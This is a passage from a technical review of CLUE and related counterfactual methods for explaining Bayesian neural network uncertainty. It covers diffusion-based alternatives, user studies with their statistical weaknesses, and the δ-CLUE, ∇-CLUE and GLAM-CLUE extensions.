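This problem is likely to be worst for epistemic uncertainty. A BNN is uncertain about a stroke that was rare in its training data, and a VAE trained on the same data had equally few examples from which to learn to draw it. Antorán and colleagues suggest training the VAE on additional unlabelled data, which is often easy to get. That would help if the additional data contained the rare stroke.

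*Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) compares five ways of producing an image about which a classifier would be more confident, and counts plain autoencoder reconstruction as one of them. It tests them on two datasets with six known causes of low confidence. The most promising methods were reconstruction, gradient descent in latent space (which resembles CLUE), and the nearest neighbour in latent space. Giving a language model the counterfactual image also made it much better at explaining why the classifier lacked confidence.

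Reconstruction can do well in such a test without contradicting the ablation. If an image differs visibly from the training data, an autoencoder that cannot reproduce the difference will remove it, and comparing the image with its reconstruction then shows the cause of the uncertainty. This works only if the classifier and the autoencoder fail on the same thing, so reconstruction cannot reveal a weakness that only the classifier has.

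The other main ablation compared searches that began at the encoder's code for the input with searches that began at the origin of the latent space. On MNIST, the two removed similar amounts of uncertainty, but starting from the encoder's code required smaller changes. On Credit, it kept the CLUEs slightly closer to the originals, and on the other three datasets it made no visible difference. Antorán and colleagues infer that CLUE could use generative models without an encoder, such as generative adversarial networks (GANs), which might suit more complex data. But the MNIST result suggests that searches without an encoder may make larger changes to such data, for which a good starting point matters most.

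### Stronger generators

A generative model with more capacity reconstructs inputs better, but it can also weaken the constraint that keeps the search realistic. At the extreme, a decoder with as many latent dimensions as pixels could output its latent code unchanged. It would have no reconstruction error, but searching its latent space would be the same as searching pixel space, so the search could produce adversarial noise.

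*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports a failure of this sort in the search for counterfactuals that change the predicted class. Its autoencoder preserves nearly everything a person can see in an image, and gradient search in its latent space produced only imperceptible, adversarial changes. Adding a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, made the changes more meaningful. Searching a latent space is therefore not enough to rule out adversarial results. CLUE probably avoids them on MNIST because its latent space has only 20 dimensions, but a VAE with so few dimensions could not reproduce a detailed photograph.

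No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have replaced CLUE's VAE with a diffusion model and searched for less uncertain versions of an input. The closest work with a stronger generator makes inputs more uncertain instead. In *Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024) trained StyleGAN2, a GAN, to accept a desired confidence level as an extra input, where confidence is the classifier's highest class probability. Lowering the confidence from 1 to 0.7 while holding the GAN's random input fixed turns a clean digit into a version of the same digit that is harder to classify. The trained GAN does this without a search.

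Le Coz and colleagues tested the idea on half-moons and on MNIST, including a version of MNIST with blur or noise added to half of the digits. In the generated images, odd shapes, noise and blur appeared to be the main sources of uncertainty. But when they classified the generated digits, the confidence was often quite different from what they had requested, and they call the results preliminary. Their measure also does not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

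Diffusion models are now common in methods for changing a classifier's label. *FiRe* (2026) traces a series of such methods and attributes their popularity to how well diffusion models capture what real images look like. *CounterFlow* (2026) uses flow matching, a related technique, to turn images of one class into another on MNIST and on small colour photographs. It notes that a VAE's reconstruction quality limited the fidelity of one earlier method, much as CLUE's ablation would predict.

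The design that would transfer most easily to uncertainty comes from regression. Ha and Bender (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, change a face photograph until a model's prediction, such as the person's age, reaches a chosen value. One of their two methods uses a diffusion autoencoder, which splits an image into a code for its overall content and a second code for fine detail. The search moves the content code and leaves the detail code alone, with a small L1 penalty on the movement:

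$$\min_{z'} \;\big(r(x') - \tilde y\big)^2 + 10^{-5}\,\lVert z' - z\rVert_1 .$$

Here $r$ is the regression model, $\tilde y$ the chosen value, $x'$ the decoded image, and $z$ and $z'$ the original and changed content codes. Replacing the squared error with the BNN's predictive standard deviation would give a method very close to CLUE. The detail code should keep most of what a VAE loses in reconstruction. But a search that leaves this code fixed might be unable to remove uncertainty caused by fine detail, such as noise or a faint mark on a scan.

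Ha and Bender's other method works on pixels and uses a diffusion model to filter out adversarial noise. It made sparser changes, while the latent method gave better images and allowed larger changes of content. They had to drop the distance penalty from the pixel method because it kept the predictions from changing. Choosing the weight of this penalty is evidently still a problem even with a stronger generator.

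*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that it can be hard to tell whether a generated counterfactual reflects the classifier, what the generator learned about typical images, or a flaw in the optimisation. The paper therefore avoids generators and builds its changes from the classifier alone. Its method aims to change a diagnosis, so the paper does not show whether the same approach could lower uncertainty without producing adversarial noise.

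The tabular method of Sokol and colleagues also has no generator, and instead uses uncertainty to keep the counterfactual plausible. It follows gradients in input space towards a target class while reducing epistemic uncertainty, both at the current point and in a small ball around it. Once the target class has a probability of at least one half, it also reduces aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic term can replace CLUE's decoder only if epistemic uncertainty is high wherever there are no data, which was not true of the half-moons BNN.

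## Do these explanations help people predict a model's uncertainty?

In two small studies by Antorán and colleagues, people who saw CLUEs predicted a BNN's uncertainty better than people who did not. The synthetic tests measure whether a counterfactual removes real uncertainty, but a reader could still learn nothing from one that does. The few studies with people mostly ask participants to predict what a model will do or to rate an explanation, and rarely look at the decisions people make with a model's help.

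### Predicting certainty from two examples

The main study used records from LSAT and COMPAS. Each question showed participants one record labelled as uncertain for the BNN and one labelled as certain. Participants then predicted whether the BNN would be certain about a third record. The BNN counted as certain if its uncertainty was below the rejection threshold.

Four groups of ten machine-learning graduate students answered 18 questions each, nine per dataset. All groups saw the same uncertain examples and test records, and only the certain example differed. One group saw a CLUE, and another saw the result of a single gradient step (local sensitivity). The other two saw real records, which a person picked for one group and a computer drew at random for the other.

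Antorán and colleagues had people who did not take the main survey choose its questions, to avoid a selection that happened to favour CLUE. One person picked the test records from pools of certain and uncertain records, without knowing that the pools differed in certainty. The same person matched each test record to a similar uncertain one. A second person, who did not see the test records, paired each of these uncertain records with a similar certain one. These pairs supplied the human-chosen examples.

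The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each group.

| Certain example | All questions | LSAT | COMPAS | Certain test records | Uncertain test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.22 | 83.33 | 81.11 | 71 | 96.25 |
| Chosen by a person | 62.22 | 61.11 | 63.33 | 38 | 92.5 |
| Random | 61.67 | 62.22 | 61.11 | 31 | 100 |
| Local sensitivity | 52.78 | 56.67 | 48.89 | 21 | 92.5 |

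CLUE's lead of 20 percentage points over the next best group is large and similar on both datasets, but it comes almost entirely from the test records the BNN was certain about. Every group did well on the uncertain records, and the group with random examples made no mistakes.

### Why most answers were "uncertain"

The percentages are consistent only if 10 of the 18 test records were certain and 8 were uncertain, so "uncertain" was the correct answer 44% of the time. The group shown random examples answered "uncertain" 83% of the time, compared with 85% for the local sensitivity group, 76% for the group with human-chosen examples and 59% for the group with CLUEs. A participant who answered "certain" to every question would have scored 56%, more than the local sensitivity group did.

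This is probably because of how the pilot's questions were chosen. A person matched each test record to the uncertain example, so the two were similar. Suppose participants gave each test record the label of whichever example it resembled more. The certain example was a random record and would usually be less similar, so they would answer "uncertain" nearly every time. They would be right about all the uncertain records and wrong about most of the certain ones, which is roughly what happened. Antorán and colleagues also suspect that participants did not use the certain examples to identify uncertain test records.

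A CLUE stays close to the uncertain example, so participants only need to compare the few features that differ. In one COMPAS question, the uncertain example is a white man under 25 who has reoffended before and has one prior conviction. The certain example is an African-American man who has not reoffended and has no prior convictions, and is otherwise identical. The test record matches the certain example except that the man is Hispanic, so it differs from the certain example in one feature and from the uncertain example in three. A participant can choose "certain" by counting these differences, without understanding why the BNN behaves as it does.

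That could still be useful, since a CLUE is meant to show which features matter. But a real record might work just as well if a computer searched the dataset for the nearest one that the BNN was certain about. The study didn't test this. The closest comparison was with human-chosen examples, which did much worse than CLUEs, but the person who chose them judged similarity by eye. Antorán and colleagues suggest that CLUE did better because its VAE can generate a suitable example where the data contain none.

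The COMPAS examples may also have been better than CLUE's usual output. To count as certain, an example needed an entropy below 0.2 nats. With the published settings, CLUE lowered the entropy of real COMPAS records above that threshold by only 0.014 nats on average, so the study probably used CLUEs that had worked unusually well.

Local sensitivity instead produced COMPAS counterfactuals that were far from the training data. In the same test on real data, their average distance from the nearest training record was 7.98, compared with 0.07 for CLUE. If the study's examples were similar, participants were comparing the test record with a person unlike anyone in the data.

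### How much the numbers can bear

Antorán and colleagues used a Wilcoxon test to compare CLUE with each alternative. The p-values were $2.3\times10^{-5}$ against human-chosen examples, $1.5\times10^{-5}$ against random ones and $2.6\times10^{-9}$ against local sensitivity. The test requires independent answers, and they concede that theirs may not be independent, but they argue that such low p-values still justify confidence in the result.

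A simple comparison of proportions that treats each group's 180 answers as independent gives almost the same p-values. But only ten people gave those answers, and someone who understands the task will tend to get many questions right. If any two answers by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of a group's average is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (18 - 1)\rho .$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 2.7, and the p-value for the comparison with human-chosen examples rises from about 0.00002 to 0.01. With $\rho = 0.2$, the p-value is about 0.04. The difference between the groups is therefore probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than reported.

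The small number of questions is a more serious limitation. The CLUE group gave 36 more correct answers than the group with human-chosen examples, and 33 of these were on the ten test records where the model was certain. A few especially helpful CLUEs could account for much of this difference. Correcting for dependence among each person's answers doesn't address this problem, because everyone in a group saw the same ten records.

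The participants were also students rather than CLUE's intended users. Antorán and colleagues treat them as stand-ins for practitioners in industry, which is reasonable if the practitioner is debugging a model. But the students knew little about college admissions or criminal justice, and they found the survey hard to follow when it showed more than one pair of examples. A doctor or a loan officer would know the subject better but would probably know less about machine learning.

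### Digits removed from the training data

In the second study, Antorán and colleagues created a source of uncertainty by removing certain digits from the training data. They used only the fours, sevens and nines of MNIST. They found 40 sevens with a dash across the stem and the 12 sevens most similar to each, and deleted all 520 from the training set. They did the same for fours with a closed, triangular top. They left the test set unchanged, so it still contained dashed sevens and closed fours. A BNN trained on the remaining digits had high epistemic uncertainty about these because they were rare in its training data.

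Ten graduate students with machine-learning expertise took part, in two groups of five. Over ten questions, both groups saw sets of five digits labelled as certain or uncertain and predicted which of these labels new digits would have. The group that also saw a CLUE for each uncertain example was right 88% of the time, compared with 67% for the other group.

This design is better than the main study's in one respect, because the experimenters knew what was making the BNN uncertain. A CLUE that removed the dash from a seven showed the true cause. But with five people per group, the difference is only about 11 answers out of 50, and the group with CLUEs had more pictures to learn from. A fairer control would have given the other group extra digits that the BNN was certain about. The experimenters also did not ask participants to name the cause, so a high score does not prove that anyone had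 noticed the dashes.

### Counterfactuals for a confidence score

Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, ran two larger studies with a simpler model. They used logistic regression with two classes, and measured confidence by the gap between the two class probabilities, $U = |2p - 1|$. Their search finds a nearby input whose confidence is on the other side of a target $T$ and whose predicted class is the same:

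$$\min_{x'}\; \lVert x' - x\rVert_{1,w} + \lvert U(x') - T\rvert .$$

The weights $w$ scale each feature by its median absolute deviation, as Wachter and colleagues recommended. The target can be above or below the original confidence, whereas CLUE only searches for lower uncertainty. These counterfactuals also avoid the problem that CLUE's prediction weight was meant to solve, because the class must not change.

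One example is a married 63-year-old in a service job who works 12 hours a week. The model predicts an income below \$50,000 with a confidence of 57.8%. If the occupation were manager, the confidence would be 30.1%. A confidence of 57.8% on this scale corresponds to a predicted probability of 79%, so these figures are easy to misread.

Le and colleagues presented the counterfactuals either in a table, which listed the original and two altered versions with their scores, or in a graph, which showed how confidence varied with one feature while the others stayed fixed. They ran two studies, one using the income data and the other using data on employees who might leave a company (HR). Each study had 90 crowdworkers in three groups of 30, who saw tables, graphs or no explanation. In each of ten questions, participants chose which of three people the model would be most confident about. A correct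 answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored zero.

Both kinds of explanation improved the scores in both studies. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, reports the effect of each kind compared with no explanation, as a rank correlation with a maximum of 1.

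| | Income, table | Income, graph | HR, table | HR, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (question score) | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Trust (questionnaire) | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The 2023 version reports all of these effects as above 0.41, but two of the four trust figures are not. People's understanding of the model did not differ significantly between graphs and tables. Participants trusted graphs more and were more satisfied with them in the income study, but not in the HR study.

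The effects on understanding are large partly because the control group had so little information. It saw the three people and the predicted class but no confidence scores, while the other groups saw scores for similar people. Guessing among three options loses a point per question on average, so a control participant with no other knowledge would do best to decline every question and score zero. To isolate the value of counterfactuals, the control group would have needed scores for unrelated people, much as the random group in the CLUE study saw an example the model was certain about.

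Le and colleagues also asked participants to explain each answer, and sorted 1,112 of these explanations by type of reasoning. The mistakes are informative:

- **Numbers for categories.** In the HR data, participants often assumed that confidence rose or fell steadily with a job level, although levels were categories with no such trend. This accounted for 39 of 41 errors on categories with tables and 21 of 27 with graphs. It never happened in the income data, which used words for categories.
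- **Trends read backwards.** Of 62 errors on numeric features, 50 came from reversing the direction of the trend.
- **Matching to the nearest example.** One participant saw in a table that a daily pay rate of 400 had the highest confidence, and so picked 247 over 200 and 201 as the closest to it. Confidence actually rose as pay fell.
- **Reluctance to extrapolate.** With graphs, some participants declined to answer because the question used values outside the plotted range.

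People who see a few examples seem to look for the one most like the new case. This habit, which led to the matching error, can fail when the reader has to infer a trend. It would have produced correct answers in the CLUE study, where the examples lay close to the question.

### From predicting a model to relying on it

CLUE's workflow computes the BNN's entropy and reports it, so the user does not need to predict whether the model is uncertain. The user needs to know whether to overrule the prediction, check a feature again or collect more data. Le and colleagues left the study of such decisions to future work. They also did not test whether trust rose only when it was warranted, which matters because an explanation that increases trust in wrong predictions does harm.

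Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did measure decisions in *Show me the evidence*, but they used explanations in words instead of counterfactuals. They gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims to check with help from a language model, whose verdicts were correct for half of them. Everyone saw the model's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents. One group also read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, another read a justification of its verdict, and the third read neither. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

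| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used incorrect verdicts | Helpfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 3.80 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 3.88 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 3.32 |

Participants found both kinds of explanation more helpful than none, but neither kind significantly affected which verdicts they used, their confidence or their trust. The group with uncertainty explanations used the fewest incorrect verdicts but also the fewest correct ones, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small benefit.

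Participants could open the evidence documents, which may have made the explanations less necessary. Among those given no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% of those who read about the model's uncertainty. Some in the second group found the explanations confusing. CLUE's users may have no such documents, so the result might not apply to them.

The uncertainty explanations came from a method also called CLUE but unrelated to the one by Antorán and colleagues. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, designed it to find passages that agree or conflict and to have the language model describe how they affect its certainty. Twelve raters compared its explanations for 40 claims with those from a plain prompt. They ranked the CLUE explanations first for helpfulness 73% of the time and the plain prompt's first 28%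 of the time. Agreement among the raters was moderate at best.

Readers in the two fact-checking studies clearly liked these explanations, but there is no good evidence that the explanations helped them make better decisions. This is a reason not to rely on ratings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes both studies, distinguishes whether an explanation seems understandable from whether it helps someone reach a goal.

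In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) asked five experts about nine images of blood cells. The model's predictions were correct with low uncertainty for three images, wrong with high uncertainty for three, and wrong with low uncertainty for three. The experts saw the prediction and an uncertainty score, and said how far they agreed. They then saw a map of the regions that contributed most to the uncertainty, and said whether it had changed their confidence.

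The experts agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses when they saw only the score. Seeing the maps then tended to raise their confidence in the correct predictions and lower it in the wrong ones with high uncertainty, as a good explanation should. But the study had no comparison group, and asking people directly whether an explanation changed their minds may encourage them to say it did.

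The results were mixed when the model was wrong and its uncertainty was low. In 4 of 15 responses, an expert became more confident in the wrong prediction. Each time, the expert's reason was that the map agreed with their own view of what was uncertain about the image. Wang and colleagues offer this as a partial defence of the maps, but an explanation that matches an expert's reasoning can evidently make a mistake more convincing.

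## Several explanations at once, and faster ones, 2021 to 2022

A CLUE shows one change that would make the model certain, but an ambiguous input often allows several. In *δ-CLUE*, Ley and colleagues start from a digit the BNN is uncertain about and find nearby versions that it confidently classifies as either a 7 or a 9. A user who saw only the 7 would learn which strokes keep the digit from being a clear 7, but not that a small change could also make it a clear 9.

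The same three researchers proposed three extensions of CLUE. δ-CLUE runs many searches within a fixed distance of the original input. ∇-CLUE ("DIVerse CLUE") optimises a set of explanations together so that they differ. GLAM-CLUE ("GLobal AMortised CLUE") replaces the search with a change learned in advance for a group of inputs. δ-CLUE appeared at a workshop in 2021, and *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* described all three in full in 2022. For MNIST and the credit data, Ley and colleagues used the BNNs and VAEs that Antorán and colleagues had trained.

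### δ-CLUE: many searches inside a ball

CLUE can already return several answers if one adds noise to the starting code and repeats the search. Ley and colleagues object that these searches may explore only a limited region, or may move far from the original because nothing constrains them. The noise setting that Antorán and colleagues published gives some support to the first objection. With a variance of 0.15 in each of 20 latent dimensions, the starting code is on average 1.7 units from the original's code. The standard deviation is less than 0.3, so nearly all the searches start at about the same distance.

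δ-CLUE keeps the CLUE loss $\mathcal{L}$ but restricts the search to a ball around the original's code $z_0$:

$$z_{\delta\text{-CLUE}} = \arg\min_{z:\ \lVert z - z_0\rVert_2 \le \delta} \mathcal{L}(z).$$

The latent radius $\delta$ is a hard limit on how far the code may move. For each explanation, the algorithm does the following:

1. Pick a random direction from $z_0$ and a random distance between 0 and $\delta$, and start there.
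2. Take one gradient step that lowers the loss.
3. If the new code is outside the ball, pull it straight back to the surface.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling, then decode the result.
5. Keep the result only if the BNN's uncertainty about it is below the rejection threshold.

The algorithm picks distances uniformly, so half of the points lie within half the maximum radius. If it picked points uniformly by volume in this 20-dimensional space, only about one in a million would lie that close to the center, since $0.5^{20}$ is about $10^{-6}$.

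Step 3 is a projection:

$$z \leftarrow z_0 + \delta\,\frac{z - z_0}{\lVert z - z_0\rVert_2}.$$

Suppose $z_0 = (1, 0)$ and $\delta = 2$, and a step takes the code to $(4, 4)$. The displacement is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the projection shortens it to $(1.2, 1.6)$ and the code becomes $(2.2, 1.6)$. (The published algorithm leaves out the "$z_0\,+$", which would centre the ball on the origin of the latent space.)

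Ley and colleagues projected the search back into the ball after every step. Letting the search run freely and discarding any result outside the ball would be simpler, but a small ball rarely contains a minimum of the uncertainty, so most results would be discarded. With projection, nearly all the results for small $\delta$ lay on the surface of the ball, and more lay inside as $\delta$ grew.

### A hard radius compared with a penalty weight

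The one-feature logistic model shows how a radius differs from the distance weight $\lambda_x$. The original is again $x = 0.5$, with an entropy of 0.663 nats, and the decoder outputs its latent code unchanged. With no distance penalty, a search that starts to the right of the entropy peak at $x = 0$ moves right until it reaches the edge of the ball, and one that starts to the left moves left.

| $\delta$ | Right-hand end | Entropy there | Left-hand end | Entropy there | Share of searches that end on the left |
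|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 1.39 | 0.500 | −0.39 | 0.674 | 22% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.269 | −1.5 | 0.475 | 38% |
| 3.5 | 4.0 | 0.090 | −3.0 | 0.191 | 43% |

A radius of 0.89 gives the smallest change that brings the entropy down to 0.5 nats. No distance weight could produce this change. By varying $\delta$, a user can get any compromise between closeness and certainty. With a threshold of 0.5, searching within a radius of 2 also finds a change that could make the model confident of the other class, but its size is about 1.9, roughly twice as large.

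The drawback is that the search uses the whole radius even when a smaller change would be enough. At $\delta = 3.5$, the right-hand result is almost four times as far from the original as the threshold requires. Adding a distance weight of 0.10 would stop that search at 3.49 instead of 4.0. The two controls can therefore be combined, with the radius setting an outer limit and the weight stopping the search before it reaches that limit.

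The radius limits movement in latent space, where one unit may alter many pixels in one direction and few in another. The weight applies to the decoded input and, unlike the radius, favours sparse changes.

A good value of $\delta$ for one VAE may also be wrong for another. Ley and colleagues repeated their search with VAEs of different latent dimensions and found that larger latent spaces needed larger balls to contain the same kinds of solution. The smallest VAEs gave less uncertain and more varied results, but only because they reproduced the digits badly, as smooth, generic shapes. CLUE's own ablation had found the same reconstruction problem.

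They chose the radius $\delta$ by trying several values. As an alternative, they suggest measuring how far the original input's code is from the nearest training examples of each class, or showing the user results for a range of radii.

### Eight digits and a hundred searches each

In the main test of δ-CLUE, Ley and colleagues used the eight MNIST test digits about which the BNN was most uncertain. They generated 100 explanations for each digit at each radius from 0.5 to 3.5. As the radius grew, the best explanations became more certain and the average distance from the original increased. A distance weight of about 0.03 offset much of the increase in distance but raised uncertainty slightly.

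The searches also found more classes as the radius grew. At small radii, all 100 searches for a digit typically ended in the same class, so repeating the search gave the user no alternatives. In one example with a larger radius, searches from an uncertain 2 produced confident versions of a 2, a 4 and a 9. Of these, the 2 needed the smallest change to reach a given level of certainty.

They also tried starting the searches along straight paths from the original's code to the nearest low-uncertainty training example of each class. Random starts found more classes and gave better results overall, even though the paths aimed at each class in turn. Choosing the best of 100 random codes without any gradient descent gave much worse explanations.

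Even a hundred searches could miss some digit classes. For one image, they produced many 7s and 9s but no 1s, 3s or 6s, and the first good 2 appeared late. If each search takes 30 steps and uses all 300 stored sets of weights, 100 searches evaluate the network 900,000 times to explain a single image. Quality also varied widely within a set, and the worst explanations were both uncertain and far from the original, so someone has to decide which ones to show.

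Ley and colleagues propose summarising the set as a probability for each class, proportional to the inverse square of the lowest score found for that class. The score combines uncertainty and distance. If the best 7 scores 0.5 and the best 9 scores 1, the 7 gets 80% and the 9 gets 20%. The square is arbitrary, and without it the figures would be 67% and 33%. They illustrate the idea with one misclassified digit, which doesn't show that these probabilities are better than the BNN's own.

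Counting how many searches end in each class would not give meaningful probabilities either. In the logistic example, the share ending on the left rises from 22% to 43% as the radius grows, even though the model and input stay the same.

### ∇-CLUE: choosing the whole set together

Since each δ-CLUE search ignores the others, many of them find nearly the same answer. A 2021 workshop abstract, *Diverse and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, gave this redundancy as the reason for ∇-CLUE, which moves $k$ codes at once and rewards them for being different:

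$$\mathcal{L}(z_1,\dots,z_k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}(z_i) \;-\; \lambda_D\, D(z_1,\dots,z_k).$$

The first term is the average CLUE loss, $D$ measures the diversity of the set, and $\lambda_D$ sets how much diversity counts. After each step, the algorithm projects every code back into the ball, and at the end it discards any result above the uncertainty threshold. The codes must start in different places, because if they all started at $z_0$, symmetry would keep them together and the algorithm would return the same explanation $k$ times.

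The form of this loss comes from Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, who wanted to give people several ways to change a decision, so that at least one might be feasible. Their measure of diversity is a determinant:

$$D = \det K, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(z_i, z_j)},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two members of the set. Each code is at distance zero from itself, so the diagonal of $K$ is all ones. For two codes a distance $d$ apart,

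$$D = \det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \frac{1}{1+d} \\ \frac{1}{1+d} & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1 - \frac{1}{(1+d)^2}.$$

Identical codes score 0, codes at a distance of 1 score 0.75, and codes at a distance of 2 score 0.89. Most of the reward therefore comes from separating near-duplicates, and moving codes that are already well separated farther apart adds little.

With three or more codes, the determinant has an advantage over the average distance between pairs, which can favour a set containing duplicates. Suppose two of three codes are identical and the other is 3 units away. The pairwise distances are 0, 3 and 3, which average 2. If each code is instead 1.5 units from the other two, the average is only 1.5, so the average distance favours the set with the duplicate. The determinant is 0 for that set and 0.65 for the evenly spaced one.

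The diversity weight has to suit the size of the set. If every pair of codes is 1 unit apart, the determinant is 0.75 for two codes, 0.5 for three and 0.011 for ten. A large weight can also make the explanations diverse but poor. With two codes at the same position and $\lambda_D = 1$, moving the second code 1 unit away lowers the loss by 0.75. Because the CLUE losses are averaged over the two codes, this can offset an increase of up to 1.5 nats in the second code's entropy. The threshold would probably then reject that explanation and leave the user with one.

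In their experiments, Ley and colleagues generated ten explanations at a time for the eight most uncertain inputs in MNIST and in the credit data, with a radius of 4 for MNIST and 1 for credit. They optimised the determinant in latent space and also measured diversity in several other ways. Raising $\lambda_D$ increased almost all of these measures, while average uncertainty increased only slightly. ∇-CLUE also needed fewer explanations than δ-CLUE to reach the same diversity. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the experiment with different random seeds would show how sensitive the method is to its starting points.

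Higher diversity scores do not necessarily mean more useful explanations. Coverage, one of the other measures, adds the largest increase and the largest decrease in each feature across the set, then averages over the features. Ley and colleagues point out that an all-black image and an all-white one are enough for the maximum score on MNIST. The number of classes in the set is closer to what a user would want to know about an ambiguous digit, but it is not very informative when there are only two classes. The different ways of reaching the same class then matter more, and Ley and colleagues had to count these by hand for MNIST.

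∇-CLUE can also build its set one explanation at a time. Given the codes $z_1, \dots, z_m$ that it has already found, it looks for the next one by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(z) - \lambda_D\, D(z_1, \dots, z_m, z).$$

The diversity term needs the minus sign to reward diversity. Both the preprint and the published conference paper print a plus sign here, although their joint loss has the correct sign. With the plus sign, an exact copy of an earlier code would minimise the diversity term, so the search would favour repetition. The scale of the determinant also changes as the sequential version adds explanations, so a weight that works for the second explanation may be far too weak for the tenth.

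Ley and colleagues tried to avoid the determinant by adding a penalty of $\lambda_D / d$ for each earlier explanation at distance $d$. But over sets of 100 explanations, diversity fell as the penalty grew, and δ-CLUE did better on every measure. The penalty seemed to push codes towards the centre of the ball, perhaps because most of the earlier ones were near its surface and repelled the later ones inwards.

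An alternative that may take less computation is to spread out only the starting codes and then run ordinary δ-CLUE searches from them. In their trials, this increased diversity, but too much spreading drove the codes to the edge of the ball and raised the final uncertainty. They leave a full comparison to future work.

Nobody has run a user study to test whether a diverse set of CLUEs explains uncertainty better than a single one. Ley and colleagues hope that the benefits found in the original CLUE user study carry over, and suggest an experiment to test which diversity measure best matches human judgement. Sokol and colleagues argue that looking for a single best explanation seems undesirable, and would rather offer several with known properties. But ten counterfactuals may be too many to compare, since the students in the CLUE study struggled with more than one pair of examples.

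Counterfactual explanations can be partly tested without human participants. Mothilal and colleagues trained a simple nearest-neighbour classifier on their counterfactuals and found that it predicted the original model's decisions on similar inputs about as well as LIME did. The same procedure could measure how much a set of CLUEs reveals about where a BNN is uncertain.

### GLAM-CLUE: one learned translation per class

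δ-CLUE and ∇-CLUE both make explanations slower to compute. GLAM-CLUE goes the other way and does nearly all of the work in advance, which is what "amortised" means here. It assumes that uncertain 4s, for example, tend to be uncertain in similar ways, so that one shift in latent space will improve most of them.

To learn the shift, the algorithm uses the BNN to sort the training data for a class into certain and uncertain examples. It encodes the uncertain ones and looks for a single vector $\theta$ to add to all of their codes. The loss is

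$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda_\theta \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \frac{1}{|Z_u|}\sum_{z \in Z_u}\ \min_{x \in X_c}\ \lVert g(z + \theta) - x\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $Z_u$ is the set of codes of uncertain examples, $X_c$ is the set of certain examples and $g$ is the decoder. The sum is small when each shifted code decodes to something close to a certain example. The other term keeps the shift short, and its weight $\lambda_\theta$ plays the same role as CLUE's distance weight. To explain a new input, one encodes it, adds $\theta$ and decodes the result.

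This loss does not include the BNN's entropy. The method assumes that an input resembling examples with low uncertainty will also have low uncertainty. Leaving the entropy out makes the method fast, because evaluating the BNN is the slowest part of a CLUE search, but it also means nothing guarantees low uncertainty for a particular input. Evaluating the BNN once on the result would be enough to check.

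Ley and colleagues tested the method mainly on uncertain 4s from MNIST. They compared it with two baselines, trying each in both pixel space and latent space. One shifted each input by the difference between the average uncertain 4 and the average certain 4, and the other replaced it with the nearest certain 4 in the training data.

| Method | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|
| Difference of means, pixel space | 0.0306 |
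| Difference of means, latent space | 0.0262 |
| Nearest neighbour, pixel space | 0.0236 |
| Nearest neighbour, latent space | 0.0245 |
| GLAM-CLUE | 0.0238 |
| CLUE | 4.68 |

GLAM-CLUE is almost 200 times as fast as CLUE, though no faster than the simple baselines. The baselines also produced 4s with low uncertainty, but these were much farther from the originals than GLAM-CLUE's. On a score that adds uncertainty to 0.03 times the distance, GLAM-CLUE did better on average than all four baselines and came close to CLUE. The original user study lacked a comparison with the nearest-neighbour baseline. On MNIST, the closest real example differs more from the input than a CLUE does, although people might still find it helpful.

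Learning the shift took another 17.6 seconds, so GLAM-CLUE saves time from the fourth explanation onwards. Ley and colleagues got their best results by using CLUEs of the uncertain training digits, instead of real digits, as the certain examples. This took longer because each CLUE requires a search. At 4.68 seconds each, 100 CLUEs would take nearly eight minutes, and GLAM-CLUE would then save time only after more than 100 explanations. The best version learned from CLUEs made with a distance weight of 0.03, the same weight as in the score, so the comparison favours it somewhat.

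The size of the speed-up depends on how the methods are run. The timings are for a CPU, and Ley and colleagues warn that they may not be representative of other models. The thesis version of CLUE, which ran in large batches with a third as many sets of weights, took only about 0.027 seconds per digit. GLAM-CLUE would also be faster in a batch, but a CLUE search evidently doesn't have to take several seconds.

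GLAM-CLUE was also better at preserving the class, with 98% of uncertain 4s still classified as 4 after the change, against 87% for CLUE. This is mostly because GLAM-CLUE learned to turn uncertain 4s into certain 4s, while CLUE minimised uncertainty without regard to class. CLUE's prediction weight $\lambda_y$ could have discouraged changes of class. The test set also had only 47 uncertain 4s, since CLUE took 220 seconds for all of them at 4.68 seconds each. If the percentages refer to these digits, the difference between the methods is about five digits.

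### What a single translation loses

A single shift works only if the uncertain examples all lie on the same side of the certain ones. Suppose the latent space has one dimension and the decoder copies its code. The certain examples are at 0, and half of the uncertain ones are at −3 and half at 3. Leaving out the penalty on its length, the loss for a shift of $\theta$ is

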